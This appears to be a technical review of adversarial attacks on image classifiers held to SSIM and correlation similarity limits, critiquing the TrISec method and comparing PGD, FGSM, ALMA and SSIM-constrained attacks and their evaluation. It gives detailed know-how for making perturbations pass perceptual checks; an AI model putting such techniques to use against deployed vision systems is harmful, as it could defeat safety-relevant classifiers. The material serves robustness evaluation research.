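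Rozsa, Rudd and Boult count an image as adversarial only if the label changes and PASS is at least τ, a threshold that depends on the dataset and the network. For an experiment on ImageNet they set τ to 0.99, the value TrISec later used for SSIM. About 250,000 of 300,000 perturbed images scored above 0.99. Their method searched along each direction for the smallest perturbation that changed the label assigned by an undefended network, and such perturbations can be very small.

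### What common budgets score

Attacks that use their whole budget have much lower SSIM scores. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) used PGD to build a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. For 256 × 256 pixel images, the mean SSIM between the perturbed and clean versions was 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. They decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible and say the two larger budgets introduce "clearly measurable structural changes".

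A limit of 0.99 is therefore far stricter than these budgets. At 8/255, the standard deviation across images was 0.07, so 0.99 is two standard deviations above the mean. By the formula above, the loss of SSIM under weak noise is proportional to the square of the noise, so reducing the loss from 0.15 at 8/255 to 0.01 requires a budget of about 2/255. This is a rough estimate, because images differ in contrast and 8/255 is fairly strong noise in smooth areas.

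The universal perturbations made with GD-UAP and its successors have a budget of 10/255, and optimisation pushes many of their values to the edge of it. They would probably fail the SSIM limit of 0.99. If they behaved like the RAID perturbations, their mean SSIM would lie between 0.63 and 0.85. A universal pattern may have a different texture, so the exact figure would have to be measured, but the texture would have to be very different for the SSIM to reach 0.99.

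Perturbations with the same budget can have different SSIM scores, because the budget only sets a maximum change for each pixel. In *Anti-I2V*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of perturbing photographs to stop video generators from animating them. All six used a budget of 16/255 and had SSIM values from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.63 for RAID at the same budget. Their PSNR values of 31 to 34 dB correspond to a typical change of about 5 to 7 grey levels, below the 16 allowed.

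### When the measures disagree

Many recent papers also report LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It compares what a trained neural network computes from the two images:

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖ w_l ⊙ ( f_lp(x) − f_lp(x′) ) ‖²

where f_lp(x) is the list of features at position p in layer l, scaled to length 1, N_l is the number of positions in that layer, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The weights w_l come from training on people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks more like the original. LPIPS is 0 for identical images and rises as they differ, the opposite direction from SSIM. Its values also depend on the network that supplies the features.

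*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) measures two attacks that use the same budget. The table lists them with the RAID perturbations and two of the six methods that Vu and colleagues compared (MIST, an earlier method, and Anti-I2V, their own).

| Source | Perturbation | Budget | SSIM | LPIPS |
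|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | PGD | 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | PGD | 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | PGD | 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Demchenko and colleagues | Latent-space attack | 3/255 | about 0.96 | about 0.24 |
| Demchenko and colleagues | Pixel-space attack | 3/255 | about 0.96 | about 0.38 |
| Vu and colleagues | MIST | 16/255 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
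| Vu and colleagues | Anti-I2V | 16/255 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The two attacks at 3/255 have almost the same SSIM, but one is much further from the original by LPIPS. Their LPIPS values are also close to those of the RAID perturbations at 16/255 and 32/255, which have far lower SSIM. The comparison between papers is loose because the experiments used different images and possibly different versions of LPIPS. Still, an SSIM value cannot be converted into an LPIPS value, and a paper that reports only one of them may be reporting the more flattering one.

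In the last two rows of the table, MIST is closer to the original by SSIM, while Anti-I2V is closer by LPIPS. Anti-I2V puts much of its perturbation into colour by converting the photograph to a format that separates lightness from colour, changing only the two colour channels and converting the result back. Vu and colleagues argue that people notice such changes less than SSIM and PSNR suggest, because these measures respond to differences in the red, green and blue values. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because Anti-I2V is also closer than MIST by PSNR (32.2 dB to 31.4 dB), and it changes broad patterns of light and dark as well as colour.

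The maximum change per pixel and SSIM can also rank attacks differently. On handwritten digits, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult compared FGSM with a variant that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. FGSM had the smaller maximum change per pixel, but the variant had significantly higher PASS scores.

### Choices that change an SSIM value

Two people can compute SSIM for the same pair of images and get different answers because public versions of the index differ in their details. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested a dozen of these versions on 3,000 distorted images and found rank correlations with human ratings ranging from 0.61 to 0.76.

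The original recommendation for the structural similarity window is 11 × 11 pixels with Gaussian weights, while the video tool FFmpeg uses a flat 8 × 8 window. For scikit-image, a widely used Python library, *Image Thresholding* (2026) gives a default size of 7, and Venkataramanan and colleagues give 11. The library uses 7 for flat windows and 11 for Gaussian ones. Some programs extend the image beyond its border, while others leave out every window that would cross it. With an 11 × 11 window, leaving those out removes five pixels on each side, so only 484 of the 1,024 positions in a 32 × 32 image count towards the average.

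The data range L should be 255 for pixel values from 0 to 255, and 1 for values from 0 to 1. Neural networks often use the smaller scale, and a program that still assumes 255 gives meaningless scores because the constants outweigh the image's own values. In the window with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, noise of 20 levels would score 0.9999 instead of 0.68. Almost any perturbation would pass a limit of 0.99, so an assessor should check this setting first.

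Many programs convert both images to greyscale before computing SSIM, using roughly 30% of the red value, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue. Raising red by 20 levels and lowering green by 10 changes the grey value by only 0.1, so an attacker could change the colours considerably with little effect on the score. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99, and advises against using SSIM on colour images. Other programs compute SSIM for each colour channel and average the results, which gives a different number.

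**Image size.** The recommended procedure shrinks larger images until the shorter side is 256 pixels. Some programs do this automatically, but scikit-image and TensorFlow do not. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which reduces fine noise. If each pixel of a 1,024 × 1,024 image changes independently by 8 levels up or down, averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels cuts the noise to 2 levels. If the original image's standard deviation within a window is 20 both before and after shrinking, SSIM there would rise from 0.93 to 0.995.

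Image size affects SSIM's structure term even without noise. *Understanding SSIM* compares a smooth dark-to-light gradient with its mirror image. At 256 × 256 pixels, the structure term is 0.86, although the gradients run in opposite directions, because each window is nearly flat and the constant C₃ dominates. At 16 × 16, the gradient is steep enough to outweigh the constant, and the term falls to −0.90.

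Khalid and colleagues set a limit of 0.99 but do not state the window, the data range or the treatment of colour. Anyone who reproduces TrISec has to choose these settings and should report them with the score.

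## Holding a perturbation to a similarity limit during the attack

A limit such as an SSIM of at least 0.99 defines which perturbed images an attacker will accept. The attacker still has to find an acceptable image that fools the model, and there are four common ways to do so:

- shrink a finished perturbation until it meets the limit;
- add a penalty for dissimilarity to the loss;
- solve a constrained optimisation problem, in which either the similarity limit or the wrong label is a fixed condition;
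- run an ordinary attack and keep the most similar image that fools the model.

TrISec shrinks the perturbation. Later attacks that use the other methods also work on networks trained to resist attack.

### TrISec's two shrinking steps

TrISec's first stage changes the image until the network gives the target class a probability of at least 0.95. Khalid and colleagues then apply their two limits in turn:

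1. Compute CR between the original x and the perturbed image x + δ. If it is below 0.95, replace δ with δ × (1 − CR).
2. Add the smaller δ to the original and run the result through the network again. If the target's probability has fallen too far, return to the gradient stage.
3. Once CR is at least 0.95, compute SSIM. If it is below 0.99, replace δ with δ × (1 − SSIM) and check the network's answer again.
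4. Stop when the image meets both limits and the network still gives the target answer.

An attacker can tighten either limit at the cost of more iterations.

The multiplier should shrink δ least when the image has almost met the limit, but it shrinks δ most then, because 1 − CR is small when CR is close to 1. The table shows how one step affects noise that is uncorrelated with the image.

| CR before the step | Noise the rule keeps | Noise the 0.95 limit would allow | CR after the step |
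|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 28% | 34% | 0.965 |
| 0.901 | 9.9% | 68% | 0.999 |
| 0.949 | 5.1% | 99% | 0.9999 |

For an image with a CR of 0.949, removing only 1% of the noise would be enough, but the CR step removes 95%. At a CR of zero, it would leave δ unchanged. The SSIM step has the same fault. At an SSIM of 0.989, it keeps 1.1% of the noise, although keeping about 95% would meet the limit.

Shrinking the noise too far can undo the attack. The linear classifier in the earlier example needed a change of about 32 grey levels per pixel to reach TrISec's confidence threshold, but only 5 to flip the label from A to B. If the image has a standard deviation of 60 levels and the noise is uncorrelated with it, CR is 0.88. The rule then keeps about 12% of the noise, which is less than 4 levels, and the label returns to A. The limit of 0.95 would have allowed 19.7 levels, well above the 5 needed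 to keep the label at B.

Bisection avoids this problem. The attacker looks for the largest s between 0 and 1 for which x + sδ meets both limits. They try s = 0.5, move to 0.75 if the image passes or to 0.25 if it fails, and keep halving the interval. Ten tests locate s to within 0.001, and none of them requires running the network. The search is reliable for correlation because CR never rises as s grows, and SSIM normally behaves the same way. The attacker then runs the network once to check the label. If the model classifies the image correctly again, the attacker needs a different pattern of noise.

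Neither rule can produce that pattern, because both change only the size of δ. TrISec never computes how CR or SSIM depends on each pixel, so its similarity steps cannot move noise to places where it would lower these scores less.

### The traffic-sign experiment

Khalid and colleagues tested TrISec on a VGGNet with 13 convolution layers, trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public set of sign photographs. They show results for five signs. After the first iteration the network already gave the target answer, but the noise was plainly visible, with a CR of 0.901 and an SSIM of 0.8133. One stop sign still had visible noise after 25,000 iterations, and the published series ends at 50,000. The best results had a CR close to 1 and an SSIM of about 0.999, and the network misread a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit with almost 95% confidence.

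This slow progress does not fit the printed formula. Starting from the first-iteration values, a single correlation step would raise CR to about 0.999 and SSIM to about 0.998, making the SSIM step unnecessary. Either the gradient stage rebuilt most of the noise after each shrinking step, or the code shrank δ less than the formula specifies. The published curves favour the first explanation, because the target's probability rose as the noise faded, and shrinking alone would normally lower it. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) also describes TrISec as raising the probability and limiting the noise at the same time.

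TrISec's final results are less impressive than they look. The 95% confidence reflects the stopping rule, which requires roughly that level. An SSIM of 0.999 corresponds to noise of about one grey level in a window with a standard deviation of 20, and Carlini and Wagner had already fooled Inception v3 with one-level changes in 2016. TrISec also took 50,000 iterations, far more than most attacks and 2,500 times as many as a 20-step PGD run.

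Five signs are too few to show how often the attack works, and the paper gives no success rate over a test set. According to its abstract, the images remained imperceptible in both "subjective" and "objective" tests, but the paper describes no test with human viewers. The experiment shows that the method can work on selected images against one undefended network.

### Would FGSM fail the same limits?

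Khalid and colleagues argue that earlier attacks control the visibility of their noise with only "a single scaling factor", which makes correlation (CR) and structural similarity (SSIM) checks more likely to catch them. To test this, they multiplied FGSM and L-BFGS perturbations by factors from 1 to 0.0001. The unscaled FGSM image had a CR of 0.72 and an SSIM of 0.29, far below both limits.

But FGSM still succeeded at one hundredth of that strength. If the noise is uncorrelated with the image, dividing it by 100 reduces its standard deviation to 0.96% of the image's and raises CR to about 0.99995. If every window had the same contrast, SSIM would rise to about 0.9998. SSIM is most sensitive to noise in a perfectly flat window, but even there it would be 0.994 for an image with a standard deviation of 60 levels, as long as the window's average brightness did not change. The FGSM image with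 the weaker noise should therefore pass both of TrISec's limits.

A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) ran FGSM on the ImageNet validation images at a strength that gave an average SSIM of about 0.998. The attack changed 83% of the labels assigned by MobileNetV2, a small undefended classifier.

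The claim is therefore true only of FGSM at a needlessly high strength. TrISec's own similarity steps only multiply δ by a scaling factor, and TrISec describes its FGSM example as imperceptible. TrISec adds an automatic similarity check, which an attacker could also add to FGSM in a few lines of code.

Saving an attacked image can alter or erase a very weak perturbation, because an ordinary image file stores whole grey levels. On an image with a standard deviation of 60 levels, the scaled FGSM noise changes each pixel by 0.58 of a level, which saving would round up to 1. On an image with a standard deviation below about 52, the changes would be smaller than half a level and would disappear. An assessor should therefore save the attacked image as an 8-bit file and reload it before measuring the similarity and checking the label.

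### Adding a penalty to the loss

An attacker can make similarity part of the search by minimising

loss(x + δ) + λ · (1 − SSIM(x, x + δ))

where the loss is low if the model gives the wrong answer. SSIM has a gradient with respect to every pixel, so each step can change the pattern of the noise as well as its strength. The weight λ sets the balance. If it is too high, the image barely changes and the model stays right. If it is too low, the noise becomes visible.

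No single penalty weight λ suits every image. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, cite earlier work in which the best weight varied by orders of magnitude between images and between models. The attacker therefore has to repeat the attack with several weights for each image. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the final SSIM will meet the limit, so the attacker must still measure it and reject images that fall short.

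Attackers still use penalties for similarity limits that are hard to enforce by clipping. *ARMOR++* (2026), an attack on detectors of faked images, sets both a pixel budget and a minimum SSIM. It enforces the budget by clipping, as PGD does. SSIM has no equally simple clipping rule because it is a non-linear function of all the pixels in a window, so the attack turns the SSIM limit into a penalty.

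Rony and colleagues compared a penalty attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's with their own constrained attack on six networks, using LPIPS as the distance. The penalty attack found closer images on the four adversarially trained networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, for example, its median LPIPS was 0.0050, compared with 0.0101 for the constrained attack. The constrained attack did better on the two undefended networks, with medians of 0.0024 and 0.0239 on ImageNet. A well-tuned penalty can thus match a constrained method, but it needs more computation. The penalty attack ran the network between about 2,300 and 8,100 times per image, while the constrained attack always ran it 1,000 times.

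### Making the wrong label the condition

The constrained attack of Rony and colleagues, called ALMA, minimises a distance D between the two images on the condition that the model gives a wrong label. For structural similarity, D is 1 − SSIM, averaged over the colour channels. The attack runs as follows:

1. Run the current image through the network and compute d, the lead of the correct class over the best wrong class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The value of d is negative exactly when the label is wrong.
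2. Update a multiplier μ, which sets how heavily d counts. It rises while the label is right and falls once the label is wrong.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers the sum of D and a penalty based on d and μ, then clip the pixels to the valid range.
4. Every ten steps, check whether the attack has found a wrong label yet. If it has not, and d has not fallen by at least 5%, make the penalty steeper.
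5. After a fixed number of steps, return the image with the smallest D among those the network got wrong.

Step 2 adjusts the weight for each image during a single run, so no search over λ is needed. If μ changes too abruptly, the penalty dominates and the perturbation grows, so ALMA averages each new value with earlier ones. On one MNIST digit, this averaging reduced the L2 size of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

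The SSIM version succeeded on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and all 1,000 ImageNet images. Its median SSIM was 0.9999995 on an undefended ImageNet network, and 0.99994 and 0.99997 on two adversarially trained versions of that network. The lowest median for any network was 0.9997, on a defended CIFAR-10 model. TrISec's limit of 0.99 allows more than 35 times the loss of similarity at that lowest median, so a method that optimises SSIM directly can easily meet it.

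These scores are for images whose pixels can take any value between 0 and 1. If the noise were spread evenly over windows with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, an SSIM of 0.9999995 would correspond to a change of about 0.02 levels, and 0.99994 to about 0.2. Rounding to whole grey levels would erase both changes. ALMA can concentrate its changes where they lower the score least, so some would survive, but the success rate after rounding has to be measured separately.

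### Splitting SSIM into two limits

*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) keeps the limit on similarity but changes its form. With the usual constants, SSIM is the product of a brightness term, S₁, and a combined contrast and structure term, S₂. The negative of each term is quasi-convex, except where the two images have strongly opposite patterns. So if two images meet a limit on one of the terms, every image on the straight line between them meets it too. The full product lacks this property, which makes it harder to optimise. The paper therefore replaces the limit on SSIM with separate limits on the two terms, S₁ ≥ ζ₁ and S₂ ≥ ζ₂.

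The attack works on a Lagrangian, a single function that combines the goal with the conditions:

L(δ, λ) = ℓ(x + δ) + λ₁(ζ₁ − S₁) + λ₂(ζ₂ − S₂) + …

Here ℓ grows with the correct class's lead over the others and is zero once the model misclassifies the image. The omitted terms keep the search in the region where the sets are convex. At every step, gradient descent changes δ to lower L. A second optimiser raises each λ whose limit the image violates and lowers the others, but never below zero. An outer search adjusts the scale of ℓ, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

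The method does not guarantee that an image meets both similarity limits, because the network makes the problem non-convex. Even if an image meets two limits of 0.99, the product is only guaranteed to be at least 0.98. When Hameed and György set both limits to 0.99 on CIFAR-10, a few of the successful images had an SSIM below 0.7.

The SSIM attack was tested in two versions. One starts from the clean image, and the other starts from the result of the elastic net attack, an older method that keeps a mixture of the L1 and L2 sizes small (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes). The target for MNIST was a network trained to resist PGD with a budget of 0.3. PGD fooled it on only 7% of the test images, while the elastic net attack and both SSIM attacks succeeded on all or almost all of them. But some elastic net images were unrecognisable. One of them, a perturbed 3, had an SSIM of 0.39. The SSIM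 attack that started from it produced another wrong label with an SSIM of 0.58, and a person could still read the digit. The two perturbations were almost the same size by the L1, L2 and L∞ measures.

The CIFAR-10 tests used 1,000 test images and three defended networks. With no minimum SSIM, both SSIM attacks fooled all three networks on every image. The strongest defence, feature scattering, trains a network on images perturbed to disturb its internal features. Against it, the SSIM attack's success rate was 10 percentage points higher than the elastic net attack's when images had to reach an SSIM of 0.8, and up to 20 points higher at 0.9. Of the elastic net attack's successful images, 4.5% had an SSIM below 0.7, compared with 0.65% for the SSIM attack.

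Hameed and György write that changes were not truly imperceptible in images with an SSIM of 0.95 or more. They use SSIM mainly to exclude images that have lost their original content, and find a limit of about 0.7 sufficient for that. Khalid and colleagues make a much stronger claim, and use a much stricter limit to support it.

### A step with a closed formula

Pochimireddy and colleagues object to penalties because a penalised loss has no direct solution and may converge slowly. They wanted an SSIM attack as simple as FGSM, in which one formula gives the best step. Like FGSM, their method replaces the model's loss with a straight-line approximation. It then finds the image that has the highest approximate loss within the similarity limits.

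In a trial on one handwritten digit, the limit on S₂ mattered about 145 times as much as the limit on S₁. They therefore required the mean brightness to stay the same and kept only the condition S₂ ≥ 1 − ε². Here ε is a tolerance for dissimilarity, not a pixel budget. The images that meet this condition fill a ball, and the highest point of a straight-line function on a ball lies on its surface, in the direction of the gradient g. Writing v for the original image minus its mean μ, the solution is

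x′ = μ + η·v + R · g/‖g‖, with η = 1/(1 − ε²) and R² = (η² − 1)·‖v‖² + C₂·η·ε²

The paper's formula for the radius R has η² where it should have η² − 1. When ε is zero, no change is allowed, so R must be zero, but the printed formula would add noise as strong as the image's own contrast. That noise would lower S₂ to about 0.67, far below the scores in the experiments, so the code presumably used the correct radius.

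The formula is an ordinary gradient step whose length depends on the image, plus a tiny increase in contrast. For small ε, the typical change per pixel is about √2 · ε times the image's standard deviation. With the ε of 0.005 used for one ImageNet comparison, a typical pixel in an image with a standard deviation of 60 would change by about 0.4 levels per step.

The similarity guarantee is weaker than that of a normal SSIM limit, for two reasons. First, the formula treats the whole image as one large window, using its overall mean and contrast. For an image with a standard deviation of 60, a limit of 0.99 would allow noise of 8.5 levels, the same as a correlation limit of 0.99, whereas a window with a standard deviation of 20 would allow only 2.9. Second, if a step fails to change the label, the algorithm treats the new image as the original for the next step, so ten steps in the same direction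 would produce ten times the noise and a hundred times the loss of similarity. The attacker must therefore measure SSIM against the true original at the end.

Pochimireddy and colleagues compared five attacks at strengths that gave nearly equal average SSIM. The table shows each attack's fooling rate in percent. FGM is a version of FGSM that limits the L2 size of the step.

| Images | Average SSIM | FGSM | FGM | PGD, L∞ limit | PGD, L2 limit | Closed-form SSIM step |
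|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.85 | 5.6 | 30.0 | 6.6 | 18.9 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 58.9 | 56.8 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 0.998 | 82.7 | 79.0 | 92.3 | 97.6 | 100 |

The new attack also had the highest success rate when all five attacks had the same average PSNR. At 65 dB on ImageNet, it fooled the network on almost every image, while the next best attack, PGD with an L2 limit, fooled it on 74%.

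Part of this lead probably comes from stopping early. The closed-form attack stops as soon as the label changes, so easy images receive very little noise and hard ones receive more. FGSM and FGM use the same strength for every image, which lowers similarity more than necessary when a weaker perturbation would have fooled the network. Comparing the attacks at equal average SSIM therefore favours the closed-form attack, whether or not the SSIM formula helps. A fairer test would use the smallest successful strength for each image in every attack. The figures also come from undefended networks. A PSNR of 65 dB corresponds to a typical change of 0.14 grey levels, which rounding could remove.

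Newer work such as *DASH* (2025), a framework for synthesising adversarial examples, still uses SSIM as the constraint. *DASH* reports that LPIPS gives similar results in practice.

### Keeping the most similar success

An attack with many steps produces an image at each step, and the last one is not always the best. Hameed and György ran 20-step PGD, checked the label and the SSIM after every step, and kept the image with the highest SSIM among those the network misclassified. They call this SSIM filtering. It needs no new gradients, no weight λ and no change to the attack.

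Filtering took little work, and it raised PGD's success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points across the three CIFAR-10 defences when the images had to reach an SSIM of at least 0.8. With a limit of 0.7, the filtered attack succeeded almost as often as unfiltered PGD with no limit.

A similarity limit also excludes most successes that should not count towards the success rate. At a budget of 20/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of one defended network from 86% to below 9%. But in some of those images an aeroplane or a deer now looked like a frog, a dog or a bird, so a person might well have agreed with the network's new label.

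The method can only select from the images that PGD produces along the way. PGD's steps are computed to raise the loss without regard to SSIM, so there may be no image that is both successful and similar enough. Filtering therefore suits an assessor who already has a PGD test and wants a quick improvement, while ALMA gives a better estimate of how similar a successful image can be. Once filtering has found a success, the assessor can also use bisection to shrink its δ until the label is about to change back.

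### Comparing attacks along a whole curve

Comparing attacks by their success rate at one similarity limit can rank the wrong attack first. In Hameed and György's MNIST experiment, the elastic net attack and the SSIM attack that starts from the clean image were equally successful up to a minimum SSIM of 0.8, and the elastic net attack was somewhat better above that. But it also produced the worst images, so comparing the lowest scores would favour the SSIM attack.

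Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, found the same problem with ordinary distances. On CIFAR-10, the success curves of the basic iterative method and a variant with momentum crossed near 100%. Researchers who tested at different distances could therefore reach opposite conclusions from correct experiments. Half of the 24 attack papers that Wu, Zhou and colleagues surveyed compared attacks at only one or a few points.

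The paper's remedy is to divide a range of distances into equal parts, run each attack with several settings, and keep the best result in each part. It then fits a curve to these results and measures the area under it. Using the best setting in each part is reasonable because an attacker can tune the attack in advance. The curve is a fifth-order polynomial, which needs more than five points under the paper's own rule, but one of its examples has exactly five. Joining the points with straight lines avoids this problem.

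The area is a convenient summary, but it depends on the chosen range. If an attack must stay above an SSIM of 0.99, its performance between 0.7 and 0.9 should not affect the ranking.

An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation makes the curve easy to draw because it gives one number per image, the highest SSIM at which the attack succeeded. Suppose the attack succeeds on four of five test images, with best scores of 0.999, 0.995, 0.97 and 0.92. The success rate is then 40% at a limit of 0.99, 60% at 0.95 and 80% at 0.9. Rony and colleagues plot the reverse, the accuracy that remains at each distance, and read the median distance at the point where the curve crosses 50%. FGSM and PGD work with a fixed budget, so an assessor has to run them at several budgets to get the same information.

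An average SSIM cannot replace the curve. If nine images out of ten have an SSIM of 1.000 and the tenth has 0.98, the average is 0.998, but one image in ten fails a limit of 0.99. An assessor should apply the limit to each image separately, count every rejected image as a failure, and use the same SSIM settings for all the attacks.

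## Whether a similarity limit spreads the noise across the image

Khalid and colleagues also meant the SSIM limit to stop the noise from gathering in one place, since they found that a high correlation does not guarantee that the noise is "scattered across the image". They are right about correlation, but limiting SSIM does not guarantee it either. For the same amount of noise, an image's average SSIM can be much higher if the noise is all in one place.

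### Why correlation does not depend on location

If the noise is uncorrelated with the image, CR depends only on the image's contrast and the energy of the noise, which is the average squared change per pixel.

Suppose an image has 100 windows of equal size and an overall standard deviation of 60 grey levels. One perturbation moves every pixel up or down by 4 levels at random. Another moves every pixel in one window up or down by 40 levels and leaves the other 99 windows unchanged. The average squared change is 16 in both cases, because 40²/100 = 16, so the earlier formula gives a CR of 0.998 for both.

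### Why mean SSIM can favour concentrated noise

If the noise in a window has a mean of zero, a variance of v and no correlation with the image, the SSIM formula simplifies to

SSIM = A / (A + v), with A = 2σ_x² + C₂

Suppose that all 100 windows are smooth, with a standard deviation of 5 levels each. (The overall figure of 60 then comes mostly from differences in brightness between windows.) With C₂ = 58.5, A is 108.5, and the two perturbations score as follows:

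- With changes of 4 levels everywhere, each window scores 108.5/124.5, so the mean is 0.87.
- With changes of 40 levels in one window, that window scores 108.5/1708.5, or 0.06. The others score 1, so the mean is 0.991.

TrISec's limit of 0.99 would reject the faint grain and accept the ruined window.

This happens because A/(A + v) falls steeply at first and then levels off. Its second derivative, 2A/(A + v)³, is always positive, so the function is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is never lower than its value at the average input. Among windows with the same contrast, a fixed amount of noise energy therefore gives the lowest mean SSIM when it is spread evenly and the highest when it is all in one window.

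FGSM is close to the evenly spread case, which helps to explain why its SSIM was only 0.29 in Khalid and colleagues' test.

A window's score cannot fall below zero under this kind of noise, so noise confined to one window in 100 lowers the mean score by less than 0.01, however strong it is. If the noise were spread evenly over all 100 smooth windows, the same limit would allow changes of only about one grey level.

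Texture also affects the score. In a window with a standard deviation of 40, A is 3,258.5, and changes of 4 levels lower the score by only 0.005, compared with 0.13 in a smooth window. Changes of 40 levels would only lower the textured window's score to 0.67. If 99 other windows were untouched, the mean across all 100 would be 0.997.

The calculation assumes that no pixel reaches black or white and that the windows lie side by side. Real SSIM windows overlap, so a noisy block also lowers the scores just outside it and has to be smaller to stay within the similarity limit. In a 224 × 224 image, an 11 × 11 window has 50,176 positions, and a noisy block of 12 × 12 pixels affects 22 × 22 = 484 of them, or less than 1%. The mean SSIM would therefore stay above 0.99 even if all 484 positions scored zero.

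The comparison also keeps the energy of the noise constant, whereas an attacker wants to change the label. In a linear classifier with weights of equal size, changing one window by 40 levels moves the score only a tenth as far as changing all 100 windows by 4. Spreading the noise evenly can therefore lower the mean SSIM less for the same change in score. Changes of half a level everywhere would lower it by 0.002, while moving the score as far with a single window would take changes of 50 levels and lower it by almost 0.01. A real network's gradient varies across the image, so the better choice depends on the network and the picture. An SSIM limit does not force the noise to spread across the image, though it does not always concentrate it either.

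### If SSIM treats the image as one window

SSIM has the same weakness as correlation when it is computed once over the whole image. With a standard deviation of 60, A is 7,258.5, and both perturbations score 0.998.

Khalid and colleagues do not say which version they used. Papers often print the whole-image formula. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) is one example.

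TrISec's published scores, however, suggest that SSIM was computed over the standard local windows rather than the whole image. For uncorrelated noise that leaves the average brightness unchanged, whole-image SSIM is about 2CR²/(1 + CR²). After the first iteration, the CR of 0.901 would give an SSIM of 0.90, but the reported value is 0.81. For FGSM, the CR of 0.72 would give 0.68, but the reported value is 0.29.

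### Attacks on part of the image

Patch attacks provide a direct test because they change only one region. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) attacked ImageNet classifiers with patches of 84 × 84 pixels, covering 14% of each 224 × 224 image. They measured SSIM both inside the patch and over the whole image.

Google Patch, an older attack that pastes in a plainly visible pattern, scored at most 0.01 inside the patch but 0.82 to 0.83 overall. An 11 × 11 window touches the patch at 94 × 94 positions, or 17.6% of the total. If those positions scored zero and the rest scored one, the average would be 0.82, which matches the overall score.

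IAP, Dutta and Zhang's own attack, is much harder to see. Its average SSIM over the whole image was 0.990 on ResNet-50, 0.996 and 0.994 on two vision transformers, and 0.985 on VGG-16. The average met TrISec's limit on three of the four networks, even though IAP changed only 14% of the pixels.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, restricted ordinary attacks to a central region. Shrinking that region from the whole image to 25% of the pixels raised the range of PGD's noise values by 289% but changed its SSIM by only 0.12%. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the range rose by 114% and SSIM changed by 0.01%. This evidence is weaker because the test used only 50 images and PGD's success rate fell from 100% to 36%. Also, with the stated step of 0.01 and budget of 0.02, the range of PGD's noise could at most have doubled, so the code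 presumably did not enforce the budget as described.

### How many pixels an SSIM-limited attack disturbs

Pochimireddy and colleagues counted how many pixels each attack, including their own closed-form SSIM attack, disturbed on ImageNet. They counted a pixel as disturbed if its value in the SSIM map, which holds the score of each window, was below 0.89. They also used GradCAM++, which highlights the regions a classifier relies on most, to find how many of the disturbed pixels lay in those regions.

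The third column of the table is an estimate that assumes 224 × 224 images with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the SSIM attack, it also assumes an image with a standard deviation of 60 levels.

| Attack | Setting | Typical change (grey levels) | Pixels disturbed | Disturbed pixels in important regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.5 | 128 | 98% | 16% |
| FGM | 100 | 66 | 67% | 20% |
| PGD, L∞ limit | 0.03 | up to 8 | 32% | 13% |
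| PGD, L2 limit | 5.0 | up to 3.3 | 30% | 17% |
| Closed-form SSIM step | 0.005 | about 0.4 per step | 4.5% | 36% |

The SSIM-limited attack disturbed by far the fewest pixels, the opposite of what Khalid and colleagues' argument would suggest. But the measure is partly circular, since it uses SSIM to judge an attack that limits SSIM. It also reflects how strong the noise is, not just how widely it spreads. Even in a perfectly flat window, noise has to reach about 2.7 levels to lower the SSIM score by 0.11, so an attack that changes every pixel by 2 levels could count as disturbing no pixels.

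Attack strength probably explains most of the difference. Pochimireddy and colleagues set each attack strong enough to fool the network on nearly every image. For FGSM, that meant changing each pixel by half the full brightness range. FGM and the first closed-form step also move the image in almost the same direction, yet their counts are 67% and 4.5%. The closed-form step computes SSIM over the whole image as one window, so its SSIM limit cannot direct noise to a particular place.

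Pochimireddy and colleagues conclude that the SSIM limit directs changes to the regions that matter for classification. FGSM disturbed nearly every pixel, and 16% of the pixels it disturbed were in these regions, so the regions cover roughly 16% of the image. For the SSIM attack the figure was 36%, about twice as high, but nearly two-thirds of the pixels it disturbed were still elsewhere. The SSIM attack also takes steps proportional to the gradient, which would put more noise where the network is sensitive even without an SSIM limit.

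### Even noise is often easier to see

Spreading noise evenly across an image is useful only if it makes the noise harder to see, and often it makes the noise easier to see. People notice noise less in textured areas like grass or gravel than in smooth ones like a clear sky, an effect called visual masking.

*Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (Quan, Guo and Srivastava, 2021) shows two noisy copies of one photograph, both with a PSNR of 19.46 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 27 grey levels. The noise is evenly distributed in one copy and produces obvious grain, while in the other it follows the features of the image and is much less noticeable.

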